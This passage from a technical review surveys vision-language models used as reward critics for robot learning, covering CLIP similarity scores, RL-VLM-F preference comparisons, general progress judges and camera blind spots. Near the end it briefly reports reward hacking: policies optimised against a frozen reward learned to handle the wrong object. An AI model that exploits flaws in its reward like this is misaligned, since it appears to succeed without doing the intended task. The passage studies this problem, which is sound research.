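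The original PaLI judge produced the best policies, followed by the separately pretrained version. The judge without pretraining gave erratic results and hardly any improvement when demonstrations were scarce. PaLI's rewards led to better policies with 20% of the demonstrations than the separately pretrained judge's did with 80%, so four times as many demonstrations didn't make up for the lack of joint training on images and text. Joint training also improved control. Policies built from the other two versions were much worse at imitation, and the researchers left them out of the practice experiments.

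### A separate vision-language model as critic

A vision-language model can also supply the reward without controlling the robot. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, which turns images and text into vectors that lie close together when a caption fits a picture. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the vector for the current image and the vector for a goal such as "a humanoid robot kneeling":

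$$R(o) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(g)\cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{image}}(o)}{\|\mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(g)\|\,\|\mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{image}}(o)\|}$$

This method needs neither demonstrations nor reward training. A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with 100% success, including kneeling and the splits. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the results, counting an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it.

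Success depended heavily on the critic's size and the look of the simulation. Kneeling succeeded every time with the largest public CLIP model and never with three smaller ones. With the simulator's original colours, the success rate was 36%. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle brought it to 100%. CLIP had learned from ordinary pictures, so it could recognise little in an abstract simulation.

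Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, found similarity scores too noisy for moving objects. CLIP's rewards were good enough to solve only the easiest of their seven simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart. One likely reason for the contrast is that a pose changes most of the picture, whereas opening a drawer changes only a small part. *Preference VLM* (2025) likewise reports that such scores are often too coarse for handling objects, and that they didn't fully track progress even in an expert's attempt.

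RL-VLM-F prompts a large vision-language model, usually Gemini Pro, to compare two images from the robot's attempts. The model describes how well each image meets the goal, then picks the better one or reports no difference. The program discards pairs with no reported difference. The remaining choices are used to train a reward network with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the network's scores serve as the reward for training the robot's policy.

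Of the three main methods, only RL-VLM-F uses a conventional learned reward model. CLIP produces a score directly, and the steps-to-go judge learned to produce one from the timing of the demonstrations. RL-VLM-F starts from comparisons, which identify the better image but don't give each new image a reward, so it trains a network to do that. This network also avoids a call to the large model each time the robot moves. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) removes the extra network by training the policy directly on the preferences, an approach similar in spirit to DPO.

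Comparing images worked better than scoring them. On the drawer task, Gemini Pro probably gave most images a score of 0, and a network trained on those scores learned to predict 0 throughout. On six of seven tasks, policies trained on comparisons did at least as well as policies trained on preferences from the tasks' own reward functions. The comparison labels were more accurate when the images differed more, and policies could learn even when many labels were wrong. However, the researchers made the robot invisible in three of the tasks so that the model would attend to the objects.

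### General-purpose judges of robot progress

By 2026, researchers were training critics for use across many robots and tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5. Its 8-billion-parameter version was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for this sort of judgement, came 11th of 22 models with an error of 0.91. But RoboReward's error reached 1.39 on data from one two-armed robot.

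*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods. Robometer, for example, estimates progress, success and which of two attempts is better. It was trained on more than a million recordings, some of them failures, from 21 kinds of robot. RynnValue predicts how many seconds remain until completion, so it is the most similar of the tested models to the steps-to-go judge.

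Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Several were good at ranking finished attempts. The top tenth according to Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol contained about twice the share of fully completed attempts as a random selection. The evaluators were much worse at noticing when a robot lost ground during an attempt:

| Evaluator | Setbacks detected (%) | Reported setbacks that were real (%) |
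|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 4.4 | 20.9 |
| Robometer, 4 billion | 26.3 | 18.1 |
| RynnValue, 4 billion | 50.7 | 15.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two frames | 35.5 | 32.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 24.4 | 73.6 |

RynnValue detected half the setbacks, but about 85% of the setbacks it reported were actually progress. These figures leave out moments when the state of the task didn't change. If RynnValue's predictions were used as a step-by-step reward, they would penalize many useful actions.

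### What the cameras miss

Cameras often can't show whether objects are in contact. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' two-armed task, the robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but none of the four cameras could show whether the peg had reached the end. The researchers added a small bonus to the reward when the simulator detected success, so that run was only partly self-scored. A real robot would need a sensor or a person to supply the same information.

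A camera can also miss the decisive detail even when it faces the right way. In tests by Liang and colleagues, over a third of single views gave only partial or insufficient evidence, and no evaluator could report this. When the view showed nothing of the task, most evaluators that compared two frames still reported progress. More cameras help if the model can use them. With extra views, one version of the critic Robo-Dopamine judged the direction of change correctly 71.3% of the time, up from 58.6%.

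Some failures look like success even when the view is clear. A robot can wipe a table and leave the stain, or set an object down neatly in the wrong place. A wrong placement is harder to spot than a drop because it looks like progress unless the judge checks it against the instruction. Success can also be temporary. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf, and two of the nine evaluators shown gave a higher score at the end than before the fall.

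Training on successful demonstrations encourages these mistakes, because later moments in them are nearly always closer to the goal. A common test measures how consistently a judge's score rises over time in successful attempts, so a score that ignores the video and counts the seconds gets a perfect result. The steps-to-go labels are also based on time, but they can teach a model more than the passage of time when the recordings include mistakes and recoveries. In the peg task, the predicted number of remaining steps rose when the robot dropped the peg.

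Optimising a policy against a reward makes the reward's remaining errors more harmful. Liang and colleagues cite *CriticHack*, in which training a policy against a frozen reward could increase both successes and cases where the robot handled the wrong object. A judge that ranks finished attempts well may therefore be safe for choosing training data but unsafe as a reward for every movement.

### Towards separate critics

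The general-purpose models of 2026 suggest that practice is moving towards critics separate from the policy, although the survey doesn't measure the trend. A separate critic can serve many policies and learn from failures that a policy shouldn't imitate. Even RECAP, the training recipe for the robot policy π*0.6, fits a value function to the outcomes of the robot's attempts instead of using the policy to judge them.

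Self-scoring remains useful within individual systems. Some failure detectors read the policy's internal activity, which can reveal a problem before it is visible on camera, but developers must refit them for each policy. The survey may understate how common self-scoring is, because it counts a policy only if researchers can query or remove its judging component separately.

The steps-to-go method could easily become a separate-critic method, because its judge is already a frozen second model and doesn't have to keep up with the robot's movements. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore propose using a far larger model for the reward, possibly one that reasons before it scores.
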